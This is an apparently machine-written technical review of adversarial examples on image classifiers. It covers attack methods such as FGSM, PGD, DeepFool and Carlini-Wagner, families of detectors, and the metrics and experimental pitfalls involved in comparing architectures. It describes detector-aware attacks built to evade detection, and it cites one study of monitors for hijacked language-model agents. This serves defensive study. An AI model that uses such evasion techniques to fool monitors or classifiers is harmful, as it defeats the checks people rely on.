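# Detectability of adversarial examples and how it varies across neural network architectures

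## Adversarial examples, detectors and the networks compared

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In image recognition, the focus of most research, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the practice of deliberately fooling learned classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues altered e-mails to get them past linear spam filters. About a decade later, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial example".

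One defence is to make the classifier harder to fool, most often by adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains. A detector instead leaves the classifier unchanged, computes a detection score for each input, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The same attack can be easy to detect on one network and hard to detect on another, and the difference depends on the attack, the network and what the detector measures.

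### Classifiers, boundaries and perturbations

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the highest probability becomes the label. Logits of 4, 2 and 1, for example, give probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 percent. Dividing all three logits by ten leaves the label unchanged but lowers the top probability to 39 percent. A network's confidence therefore depends on the scale of its logits as well as their order, and two networks with the same accuracy can have logits of different scales.

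The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal, and an image's boundary distance is the size of the smallest change that moves it onto the boundary. This distance depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a perturbation r. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, √(r₁² + … + rₙ²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |rᵢ|. A perturbation budget, written ε, is the maximum size allowed under the chosen norm.

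The choice of norm matters when networks take images of different sizes. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values, so a perturbation within this budget can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.7. A 224-by-224 photograph from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, has 150,528 values, which raises the limit to 12.2.

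### How the standard attacks choose a perturbation

Most attacks solve one of two problems, which *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) presents together. Some look for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. Others look for the perturbation within a fixed budget that most increases the classifier's loss, the quantity that training reduces and that is high when the correct label gets a low probability. Both kinds usually use the gradient of the loss or of the logits with respect to the input, which shows how to change each pixel value.

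The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it from the observation that networks behave almost linearly around an image. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn, which can be large even when ε is tiny, because n is large. For a network the gradient plays the part of the weights:

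x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss. Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, whether or not a smaller change would have been enough.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it starts from a random point within the budget and then applies

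xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π moves any point that has left the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. The procedure has no instruction to stop when the label flips. It goes on raising the loss for as many steps as the attacker has set, and Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss climbs quickly and then levels off.

DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts with a linear classifier of two classes, f(x) = w·x + b, for which the shortest route to the boundary has an exact formula, r = −f(x)w/‖w‖₂². For a real network with many classes, the algorithm replaces each logit with its linear approximation at the current point. It estimates the distance to each rival class as the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between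 their gradients. It then steps to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats until the label changes. Because the result can land exactly on the boundary, the algorithm lengthens the total perturbation by 2 percent to cross it. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, the average DeepFool perturbation had 0.19 percent of the Euclidean length of the image. The figure for FGSM was 4.7 percent, with ε set to the smallest value that fooled the network on 90 percent of images.

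The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also looks for a small change but lets the attacker decide how firmly the classifier should be wrong. In its ℓ2 version it minimises

‖r‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x + r) − Zₜ(x + r), −κ)

where Z stands for the logits, t is the wrong class that the attacker wants, and c balances the two terms. The second term stops falling once the logit of class t leads every other by κ, so beyond that margin only the size of the perturbation counts. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their own attacks, which leaves the image close to the boundary, where the two leading classes have nearly equal probabilities and neither can be much above one half. A margin of κ makes the wrong class at least exp(κ) times as probable as any rival, or about 148 times for κ = 5. Since logit scales differ, the same κ can mean a slight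 push on one network and a long one on another.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning, because they had found that many published defences looked strong only because the attacks used to test them were badly set up. Two of the four are versions of PGD that start with a step of 2ε and halve it when progress stalls. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other raises a ratio of logit differences that stays the same when all logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves an input across the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random square-shaped changes, keeping those that help. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than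 the original papers had reported for all but a couple of the more than 50 defended classifiers that Croce and Hein tested.

DeepFool, FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 stop near the decision boundary. PGD tends to push well past it when the budget allows, and so does Carlini-Wagner with a large κ. FGSM takes a single step, which may end deep inside the wrong class or, if it was too short or badly aimed, still inside the right one. A set of AutoAttack images can include some near the boundary and others well past it, so the attack's name is not enough to determine how far an image lies from the boundary.

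A small change to an adversarial image that lies just past the boundary can undo the attack. Stored images have whole-number brightness values, and Carlini and Wagner noted that rounding their perturbed images to whole numbers slightly weakened their attack, though this rarely mattered for FGSM, which makes coarser changes. Some detectors use this sensitivity to small changes.

### The networks

All of these attacks except Square Attack need only gradients, so the same code runs on any of the usual image classifiers. The classifiers differ in their internal computation, and therefore in the gradient that the attack follows. In each one, a backbone turns the picture into a list of features, and a small final layer turns the features into logits. The backbones in this field fall into three broad families.

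Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a patch, often three by three pixels, and applies the same weights at every position. A single layer therefore combines only neighbouring values, and combining information from distant parts of the image takes many layers. VGG, from the University of Oxford, is a plain stack of layers. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and each layer's only input is the previous layer's output. ResNet, from Microsoft, adds shortcuts around short runs of convolutions. A residual block computes y = x + F(x), where F is the run of convolutions, so the layers learn a correction to their input instead of a full replacement. The shortcut also gives gradients a direct path back to the input, which made networks of 50 or 100 layers practical to train.

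An ordinary convolution filters across space and mixes channels (a layer's parallel maps) in one operation. MobileNet, which Google designed for phones, splits this work between a depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately, and a one-by-one convolution, which mixes the channels at each position. With 128 input and 128 output channels, an ordinary three-by-three convolution has 147,456 weights, while the two smaller convolutions together have 17,536. EfficientNet uses the same kind of block, adds a step that rescales each channel according to the content of the whole image, and increases depth, width and image resolution together by a fixed rule.

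Vision transformers replace the sliding filter with attention. The original Vision Transformer (ViT), also from Google, cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches and represents each patch by a vector. In every layer, each patch takes a weighted average of information from all the patches, so distant regions can influence each other from the first layer. The network computes these weights from the image itself, whereas a convolution's weights stay fixed after training. Swin, a transformer from Microsoft, restricts attention to small windows and shifts the windows from one layer to the next so that information can cross their edges. It also merges neighbouring patches in deeper layers. This design restores some of the local, coarse-to-fine structure of a convolutional network.

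Pretrained networks from these families differ in training as well as architecture. Developers have often trained transformers on larger datasets, and with stronger data augmentation, than they used for VGG or the early ResNets. A gap in detection between a pretrained ViT and a pretrained VGG may therefore come from the architecture, the data or the augmentation, and only an experiment that trains both networks the same way can isolate the effect of architecture.

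### What detectors read

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, surveyed several dozen detectors and grouped them by technique and by whether they were trained on attacked images. Grouping detectors by their input is more useful for comparing networks, because the input determines how closely a detector depends on the classifier it protects.

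Some detectors use only the image and don't need the classifier to check a new one. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell clean images from attacked ones. Kherchouche and colleagues used natural scene statistics, which are regularities in the brightness of ordinary photographs that perturbations tend to disturb.

Other detectors use the classifier's output scores. Aigrain and a colleague trained a small network to distinguish the logits of attacked images from those of clean ones. Monteiro and colleagues compared the outputs of two classifiers, assuming that an attack would not cause both to make the same mistake.

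A larger group of detectors uses the network's internal features. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe one design that trains a chain of small classifiers, one per layer, each working on a compressed summary of that layer's output. Others estimate how far an input's features lie from those of the clean training images. These methods have the most information to work with and are also the most closely fitted to one particular network.

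The last group of detectors changes the input and measures the classifier's response. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels or blurs the picture slightly, then measures how much the classifier's probabilities change. Zuo and a colleague erase some pixels, fill the holes from the surroundings and check the classifier's confidence in the repaired image. An adversarial example just past the boundary should be easy to detect this way, since a small disturbance can move it back across, but one deep inside the wrong class may keep its label after blurring as reliably as a clean photograph.

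### Why detectability is not a property of the image

Detectability means how well a given detector separates clean from attacked inputs, for a given classifier and attack. Researchers often summarise it by the ROC-AUC, the probability that a random attacked input gets a higher detection score than a random clean one. They also report the detection rate at a chosen threshold and the false positive rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. These figures depend on the classifier as well as the images, since a perturbed image that fools a ResNet but not a ViT is an adversarial example only for the ResNet.

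An attack that fools two classifiers can be easier to detect on one than on the other. Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM with ε = 0.25 against two classifiers of handwritten MNIST digits. A shallow softmax classifier mislabelled 99.9 percent of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 79.3 percent. A maxout network, which is deeper, mislabelled 89.4 percent, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. A detector that flags any input on which the classifier is less than 90 percent confident would probably catch many of the softmax classifier's errors but few of the maxout network's.

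The effect of PGD also depends on the network. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly for any one image and network, but were much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. This compares training methods, not architectures, but it shows that the budget alone does not determine how wrong the classifier ends up.

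Rescaling a classifier's logits can affect both attacks and detectors without changing the decision boundary. Croce and Hein studied a CIFAR-10 classifier whose logits were so large that almost every entry of the loss gradient rounded to zero in floating-point arithmetic, leaving PGD with almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient and made the attack work without changing any predicted label. The same division changes every softmax probability, so a detector that uses those probabilities would give different scores on two classifiers that assign the same label to every image.

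The classifier affects the measured detection rate even when the detector reads only the image. Such a detector gives a particular picture the same score whichever classifier is attacked, but the attacker computes each perturbation from the classifier's gradients, so the pictures it receives depend on the classifier. The classifier also determines which pictures count, because Aldahdooh and colleagues define the detection rate over only those attacked images that fooled it. Their overview table grades published detectors with stars instead of printing the reported percentages, because the original tests had used different classifiers, datasets and attacks.

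### Three meanings of transfer

Attack transfer means that an adversarial example made against one classifier also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues observed it between different architectures. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, it happens because the directions that lead most directly to the decision boundary are similar across networks, so a step across one network's boundary often crosses another's. Transfer rates between two networks can differ depending on which one is attacked first. In a test by Goodfellow and colleagues, examples made against an ordinary maxout network fooled an adversarially trained one 19.6 percent of the time, while examples made against the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9 percent.

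A detector may fail to recognise a new attack even when the classifier stays the same. A detector trained on FGSM images may have learned features specific to FGSM, such as a change of exactly ε at nearly every pixel, and may miss a Carlini-Wagner image that lacks them. Detectors trained only on clean images avoid this dependence on the training attack, but they can still fail when attacked images resemble clean ones in whatever they measure. The hardest new attack to detect is a detector-aware one, which is designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time.

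Detector transfer means using a detector built for one classifier with a different classifier. Some detectors must be rebuilt first. For example, a detector fitted to the 2,048 final features of a ResNet-50 cannot accept the 768 that a base-size ViT produces. A logit-based detector can run on any classifier with the same classes, but its threshold may be wrong for the new logit scale. An image-based detector runs without adaptation, but it may not recognise perturbations computed from another network's gradients.

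A detector may fail to transfer between two networks even when attacks do. An image that fools both networks can lie just past the decision boundary of one and deep inside the wrong class of the other. A test based on blurring would then flag the image on the first network but miss it on the second. An experimenter who moves a detector to a new classifier also has to decide whether to reuse the old adversarial images or attack the new classifier afresh. If the experimenter reuses the old images without first removing those that don't fool the new classifier, a low detection rate may mean only that many of the images are no longer adversarial.

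## Comparing the scores of clean and attacked images

To test a detector, an experimenter runs it on a set of clean images and a set of attacked ones, which gives two lists of scores. By convention, a higher score means a more suspicious image. The attack is easier to detect when the two lists are further apart, but researchers measure this separation in several ways, which can rank two networks differently.

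For example, in a hypothetical network A, the scores of clean images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and the scores of attacked images follow N(2, 1).

### Overlap, ROC-AUC and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance

Two histograms on the same axis give the fullest picture. If p₀ and p₁ are the densities of the clean and attacked scores, the area under both curves is

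overlap = ∫ min(p₀(s), p₁(s)) ds

which is 0 for complete separation and 1 for identical distributions. On network A the curves cross at a score of 1, and the overlap is 0.32. With only a few hundred images the estimate depends heavily on the width of the bins, because very narrow bins hold few images each and make the overlap look smaller than it is. A histogram can still reveal things that a single number hides, such as a second peak of attacked images in the middle of the clean ones.

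ROC-AUC needs no bins. It compares every attacked score tⱼ with every clean score sᵢ and counts a tie as half:

ROC-AUC = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ [1(tⱼ > sᵢ) + ½ · 1(tⱼ = sᵢ)]

where n and m are the numbers of clean and attacked images, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The name comes from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate (the share of attacked images flagged) against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. ROC-AUC is the area under this curve. For two normal distributions it equals Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₀² + σ₁²)), where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Network A has a ROC-AUC of Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92. Only the order of the scores counts, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing.

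The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = maxₛ |F₀(s) − F₁(s)|

where F₀(s) and F₁(s) are the shares of clean and attacked scores at or below s. When attacked images tend to score higher, D is also the largest lead of the true positive rate over the false positive rate at any threshold. On network A that threshold is 1, which flags 84 percent of attacked images and 16 percent of clean ones, so D is 0.68.

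Unlike ROC-AUC, D also responds to a change in spread. If clean scores follow N(0, 1) and attacked scores have the same mean but a standard deviation of 3, ROC-AUC is exactly 0.5, while D is 0.24. A detector that flagged any score more than 1.57 away from zero would catch 60 percent of the attacks and flag 12 percent of the clean images. A ROC-AUC of 0.5 therefore rules out a consistent upward or downward shift, but the scores may still help distinguish attacked images from clean ones.

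D can also be used to test significance. With 100 scores in each list, a distance of about 0.19 is enough to reject, at the 5 percent level, the hypothesis that both lists come from the same distribution. With 10,000 in each, 0.02 is enough, but a distance that small is useless for detection, because even the best threshold would flag a percentage of attacked images only two points higher than the percentage of clean ones.

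### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

ROC-AUC covers every threshold, including ones no operator would choose because they flag half of all clean images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) ask researchers to report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and preferably the whole ROC curve. When they trained two published detectors on CIFAR-10, the detectors had to flag 40 percent of the clean images to catch 70 percent of the attacks.

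Networks with the same ROC-AUC can differ greatly in how many attacks they catch at a false positive rate of 1 percent. On network A, the threshold for that rate is 2.33 and catches 37 percent of the attacks. If another network had the same clean scores but attacked scores with mean 4.47 and standard deviation 3, its ROC-AUC would also be 0.92, yet the same threshold would catch 76 percent. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) recommends one remedy, a bounded AUC, which measures the area only up to the highest false positive rate that the application can tolerate.

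Detection rates can be compared only at the same false positive rate. Network A's detector catches 37 percent of attacks when it is allowed to flag 1 percent of clean images, 64 percent at 5 percent and 76 percent at 10 percent. Aldahdooh and colleagues compared detectors with different target false positive rates (1, 5 or 10 percent). On MNIST, averaged over attacks that used the classifier's gradients, the detector SFAD caught 90.0 percent and MagNet 78.7 percent. But SFAD flagged 10.8 percent of the clean digits and MagNet only 0.2 percent, so these averages don't show which detector is better.

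Researchers must also set the threshold on different images from the ones they use to test it. Arp and colleagues warn that calibrating a threshold on the test data inflates results, and they advise using a separate validation set. That set has to be large when the target false positive rate is low. With 1,000 clean validation images, a threshold set for a 1 percent false positive rate depends on the ten highest scores, and the actual rate could easily be 0.5 or 1.5 percent.

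### One threshold on two networks

Suppose a second network, B, has clean scores that follow N(1, 1) and attacked scores that follow N(3, 1). Every score is one unit higher than on A, so the ROC-AUC is again 0.92, and the overlap and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance are also unchanged. However, a detection threshold must be one unit higher on B than on A to give the same error rates.

| Threshold | Clean flagged on A | Attacked flagged on A | Clean flagged on B | Attacked flagged on B |
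|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 (set for 5% on A) | 5% | 64% | 26% | 91% |
| 2.645 (set for 5% on B) | 0.4% | 26% | 5% | 64% |

Replacing network A with network B while keeping the threshold of 1.645 would increase false alarms fivefold. Replacing B with A while keeping B's threshold would eliminate almost all false alarms, but also most detections. Equal ROC-AUC shows that the detector can rank images equally well on both networks, but it does not determine where the threshold should be.

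In this example, the operator only needs to reset the threshold. They run clean images through network B and set the new threshold at the score that 5 percent of them exceed, which requires no attacked images. If the ROC-AUC had fallen instead, the scores would separate attacked images from clean ones less well, and no new threshold could fix that, so the detector itself would have to change. When an experiment moves a detector to another network and reports only its performance at the old threshold, readers can't tell which of these problems occurred.

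### When attacks are rare

Test sets usually contain as many attacked images as clean ones, while in use attacks may be very rare. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, depends on the proportion π of images that are attacked:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose one image in 1,000 is attacked and network A uses its 5 percent threshold. Among a million images there are 1,000 attacked ones, of which the detector catches 639. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 clean images. Only about 1.3 percent of the alarms are real. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1 percent would raise precision to about 12 percent, but the detector would then catch only 14 percent of the attacks.

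*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) traces the base-rate argument in computer security to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection. Erbacher finds that most learned intrusion detectors still flag about one in a hundred harmless events, and that only rare exceptions flag as few as one in a thousand. Arp and colleagues give a more favourable case, in which a detector catches 99 percent of attacks with a 1 percent false positive rate. If there are 100 harmless items for each attack, that detector still raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

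Precision also depends on the choice of clean examples. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.879 for a detector that monitors software agents built on language models. At an attack rate of 2 percent, its precision was 0.117 when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 0.039 when they were all deliberately difficult. At an attack rate of 0.1 percent, with a mixture of ordinary and difficult harmless cases, precision fell to 0.004, or one real attack per 250 alarms. For image detectors, the difficult clean cases could be blurred, noisy or heavily compressed photographs, which standard test collections may underrepresent.

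### What a ROC-AUC below 0.5 means

A ROC-AUC of 0.2 means that a random attacked image gets a lower score than a random clean one about 80 percent of the time. The detector responds to the attack in the wrong direction, and reversing the sign of every score would give a ROC-AUC of 0.8. Small departures from 0.5 may be due to chance. With 100 clean and 100 attacked images, the ROC-AUC of a detector that cannot tell them apart has a standard error of about 0.04, so a value of 0.45 would not be unusual.

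A detector that treats low confidence as suspicious can rank attacked images as safer than clean ones. This happens when PGD moves images so far past the decision boundary that the network is more confident about them than about clean images. How far PGD moves them depends on the network, so the ROC-AUC may fall below 0.5 on one network and not on another.

Carlini and Wagner found a reversal of this kind in a detector by Feinman and colleagues. The detector estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class cluster around an input in the network's last hidden layer, and it flags inputs in sparse regions. It caught Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, 80 percent of the attacked images lay in denser regions than their own originals, so the assumption that attacks move images into sparser regions was wrong for most images on that network. This doesn't imply a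 ROC-AUC of exactly 0.2, because ROC-AUC compares random pairs of clean and attacked images rather than each attacked image with its original.

A detector-aware attack can produce the same effect deliberately. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests detectors on new networks using attacks whose objective rewards a lower detection score as well as a wrong label, and the reward continues after the score drops below that of a typical clean image. Reversing the detector, so that it flags low scores instead of high ones, is a poor defence because an attacker can aim for high scores just as easily. A reversed confidence score would also miss attacked images that stop near the decision boundary.

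### Testing a batch instead of an image

All the measures so far describe a detector that evaluates one image at a time. A two-sample test instead checks whether a batch of incoming images could have come from the same distribution as a reference set of clean ones. Its test power is the probability that it flags a batch that contains attacked images.

Testing a batch of images together can detect differences far too small to detect in one image. Suppose an attack raises the average score by only 0.2, from N(0, 1) to N(0.2, 1). The ROC-AUC for single images is 0.56, barely above chance. But the average of 100 scores has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate detects the attack 64 percent of the time, and with 400 images it does so 99 percent of the time. If only ten of the 100 images are attacked and each scores 2 higher than a clean one, the batch average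 also rises by 0.2, and the test again detects the attack 64 percent of the time, though it does not identify which images were attacked.

A test of averages misses differences of other kinds, so researchers often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can compare whole sets of pixel values or network features. It relies on a kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity. The common Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones, with σ setting the scale. Then

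MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are independent draws from the clean distribution, y and y′ are independent draws from the distribution behind the batch, and E is the average. If the two distributions are the same, similarity within each equals similarity between them, and the result is zero.

The statistic is rarely exactly zero on a finite sample, so the test needs a threshold. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a permutation test in which the defender pools the reference images and the batch, shuffles them into two new groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the statistic. The defender repeats this many times to see how large the statistic gets by chance, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5 percent of the repetitions exceed. If the batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference set, the chance of a false alarm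 is at most 5 percent. If the defender computes the features of both sets on a new network, the same procedure gives a new threshold, so the shift between networks A and B would not cause a problem. A benign change, such as a new camera, can still set off the alarm, because the test checks for any difference in distribution.

Early results with MMD conflicted. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size if the test rejected the batch in all 200 repetitions. Fifty attacked inputs were enough for most datasets and classifiers. Ten were enough for an attack on support vector machines, but the test failed on MNIST digits altered to fool decision trees. The attacks differed as well as the classifiers, so this contrast can't be attributed to the classifier alone. Carlini and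 Wagner then ran the test on images from their own attack and found no difference on CIFAR-10, even with all 10,000 test images.

*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) attributed such failures to how researchers had applied the test. Gao, Liu and colleagues replaced the Gaussian kernel with one based on a deep network, tuned it for test power, and used the wild bootstrap, a resampling method that allows for dependence between attacked images. The revised test can detect attacks, but it needs large batches. When Zhou and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 against PGD with ε = 4/255, it detected 29 percent of attacked batches of 10 images and 83 percent of batches of 50. When 80 percent of a 50-image batch was clean, the test raised an alarm 5 percent of the time, about as often as for a wholly clean batch. Zhou and colleagues'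 own USAD test, which uses the spread and stability of features, needs fewer images.

The same scores can therefore give high power on a large batch and low ROC-AUC on single images. A comparison of networks has to use the same kind of test, batch size and share of attacked images for each one.

### Differences that do not come from the architecture

Even with a suitable measure, two architectures can appear to differ because of how the experiment was designed, and the attack budget is a common cause. Suppose a typical image lies 1/255 from the decision boundary on one network and 4/255 on another, measured in ℓ∞. With ε = 8/255, PGD can move the image eight times the distance to the boundary on the first network but only twice that distance on the second. A detector that looks for images near the boundary will therefore do better on the second network. Equal ε is the right choice for measuring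 what an attacker limited to a given visible change can achieve. To compare networks at the same relative distance past the boundary, the experimenter should give each image a budget that is a fixed multiple of its own boundary distance, and repeat the test for several multiples. Attacks such as DeepFool give only upper estimates of that distance, and these may be looser on one network than on another, so it is worth checking them with a different attack.

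Failed attacks can distort the detection rate. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of the images that fool the classifier and 10 percent of those that don't. If the attack succeeds on 95 percent of images on one network and 60 percent on another, counting every perturbed image gives detection rates of 86 and 58 percent, although the detector works equally well on both. Failures are common. In the tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues, the MNIST classifier still labelled 39 percent of the digits correctly under the ℓ∞ Carlini-Wagner attack. They counted only successful attacks, which removes this distortion but can still skew the comparison, because the images that fool a resistant network may be the ones closest to its decision boundary. A fair comparison includes the attack's success rate and a separate result for the images on which it fooled both networks.

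Some experimenters leave out clean images that the network misclassifies, both when choosing images to attack and when assembling the clean set. Not attacking them makes sense, since they are already wrong, but they should stay in the clean set. The network often has low confidence on such images, and a detector is likely to flag them. Say it flags 3 percent of correctly classified clean images and 40 percent of misclassified ones. Leaving out the misclassified images gives a false positive rate of 3 percent on every network, while including them gives 4.9 percent on a network with 95 percent accuracy and 14.1 percent on one with 70 percent. A defender doesn't know which images the network has misclassified, so cannot remove them. Arp and colleagues use the term "selective snooping" for cleaning data with information that is unavailable in practice. The false positive rate should therefore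 cover all clean images, with separate figures for the correctly and incorrectly classified ones.

Unequal accuracy causes problems beyond the choice of test images, since a poorly trained network may place many clean images close to its decision boundary. Vashagh and Razavi-Far rejected any classifier with a validation accuracy below 50 percent. On the STL-10 image collection, they trained MobileNetV2 for 120 passes through the data and the ResNets for 40, because the shorter schedule had left MobileNetV2 too inaccurate. A minimum accuracy excludes broken classifiers but still allows large differences in accuracy among the rest. A stricter design would train all the architectures in the same way, compare versions with similar accuracy, and repeat each training run from several random starting points. If two ResNet-18s trained from different starting points differ in ROC-AUC by as much as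 a ResNet-18 and a MobileNetV2, the experiment gives no evidence that architecture affects detectability.

Input scaling can change an attack's strength without anyone noticing. Many networks subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If the attack code applies ε = 8/255 after this normalisation, the equivalent pixel change is 2/255 for a network that divides by 0.25 and 4/255 for one that divides by 0.5. Vashagh and Razavi-Far convert ε and the step size so that both still correspond to the intended pixel changes. Resizing also matters, because doing it after the attack smooths the perturbation. The safest approach is to treat resizing and normalisation as part of the classifier, compute the attack on the original image, and measure ε there.

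## Theory and measurement of the decision boundary

Adversarial perturbations of the same maximum size move an image further past the decision boundary on some networks than on others, and many detection scores depend on that distance. A short calculation gives the exact distance from an image to the boundary of a linear classifier, but the calculation is only approximate for a deep network, so researchers estimate the boundary's distance and shape by running attacks.

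### The shortest perturbation for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes computes f(x) = w·x + b and picks the class from the sign of f(x). A perturbation r takes the image x to the boundary if f(x + r) = 0, which means that

w·r = −f(x)

Many perturbations satisfy this equation, and the boundary distance is the length of the shortest one. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, |w·r| cannot exceed ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, so the Euclidean length of r must be at least |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. Only a perturbation parallel to w attains this minimum, which gives the formula behind DeepFool:

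r = −f(x)w/‖w‖₂²

The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, so the shortest route meets the boundary at a right angle.

For the ℓ∞ norm, Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy-Schwarz and gives |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖₁‖r‖∞, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is therefore |f(x)|/‖w‖₁. The perturbation −f(x)·sign(w)/‖w‖₁ attains this distance by changing every input with a nonzero weight by the same magnitude. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this perturbation in the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool.

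The sum ‖w‖₁ equals the length ‖w‖₂ when only one weight is nonzero, and it is √n times as large when all n weights have the same magnitude. For CIFAR-10 images √n is about 55, so two linear classifiers with the same ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary could differ in ℓ∞ distance by a factor of about 55.

To see how this affects detection, suppose two linear classifiers, A and B (unrelated to the networks in the earlier examples), both give an image the score f(x) = 5.

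| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights w | (3, 4) | (0, 5) |
| ℓ2 distance | 5/5 = 1 | 5/5 = 1 |
| Shortest ℓ2 perturbation | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, −1) |
| ℓ∞ distance | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | 5/5 = 1 |
| Score after an ℓ∞ attack of size 1 | −2 | 0 |

The ℓ2 distances are equal, but the shortest perturbations point in different directions. An ℓ∞ attack of size 1 can change both inputs by 1. On A, the two changes lower the score by 3 and by 4, which leaves it at −2, well inside the wrong class. On B, only the second input affects the score, and the attack moves the image exactly onto the boundary.

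If f(x) is the gap between two logits, a slightly larger budget of 1.01 gives the wrong class a probability of 89 percent on A and 51 percent on B. A detector that flags any confidence below 80 percent would catch the attack on B and miss it on A. An ℓ2 attack of length 1.2 brings f(x) to −1 for both images, giving the wrong class a probability of 73 percent, so the same detector would catch both. Whether A and B differ in detectability depends on the attacker's norm.

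### The linear approximation in deep networks

In a deep network the effective weights change from one point to the next. Let F(x) be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of a rival, so that the boundary between the two classes lies where F(x) = 0. Near an image,

F(x + r) ≈ F(x) + ∇F(x)·r + ½ rᵀHr

where the gradient ∇F(x) contains the first derivatives of F, and the matrix H, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives. Without the last term this is a linear classifier with weights ∇F(x), and the boundary distance is about F(x)/‖∇F(x)‖₂, the estimate that DeepFool uses.

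With many classes, the nearest boundary may belong to a class other than the runner-up. Suppose the correct class's logit is 2 above the runner-up's and 3 above a third class's. If the gradient of the gap has length 4 for the runner-up and 10 for the third class, the estimated distances to their boundaries are 0.5 and 0.3, so the third class's boundary is closer. A detector that used the gap between the top two logits to measure distance would misjudge how close this image is to the nearest boundary.

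F is zero everywhere on the boundary, so its gradient there is perpendicular, or normal, to the boundary. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is parallel to the normal at the point where it arrives. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the normals near different images are strongly correlated and together span only a small part of the input space.

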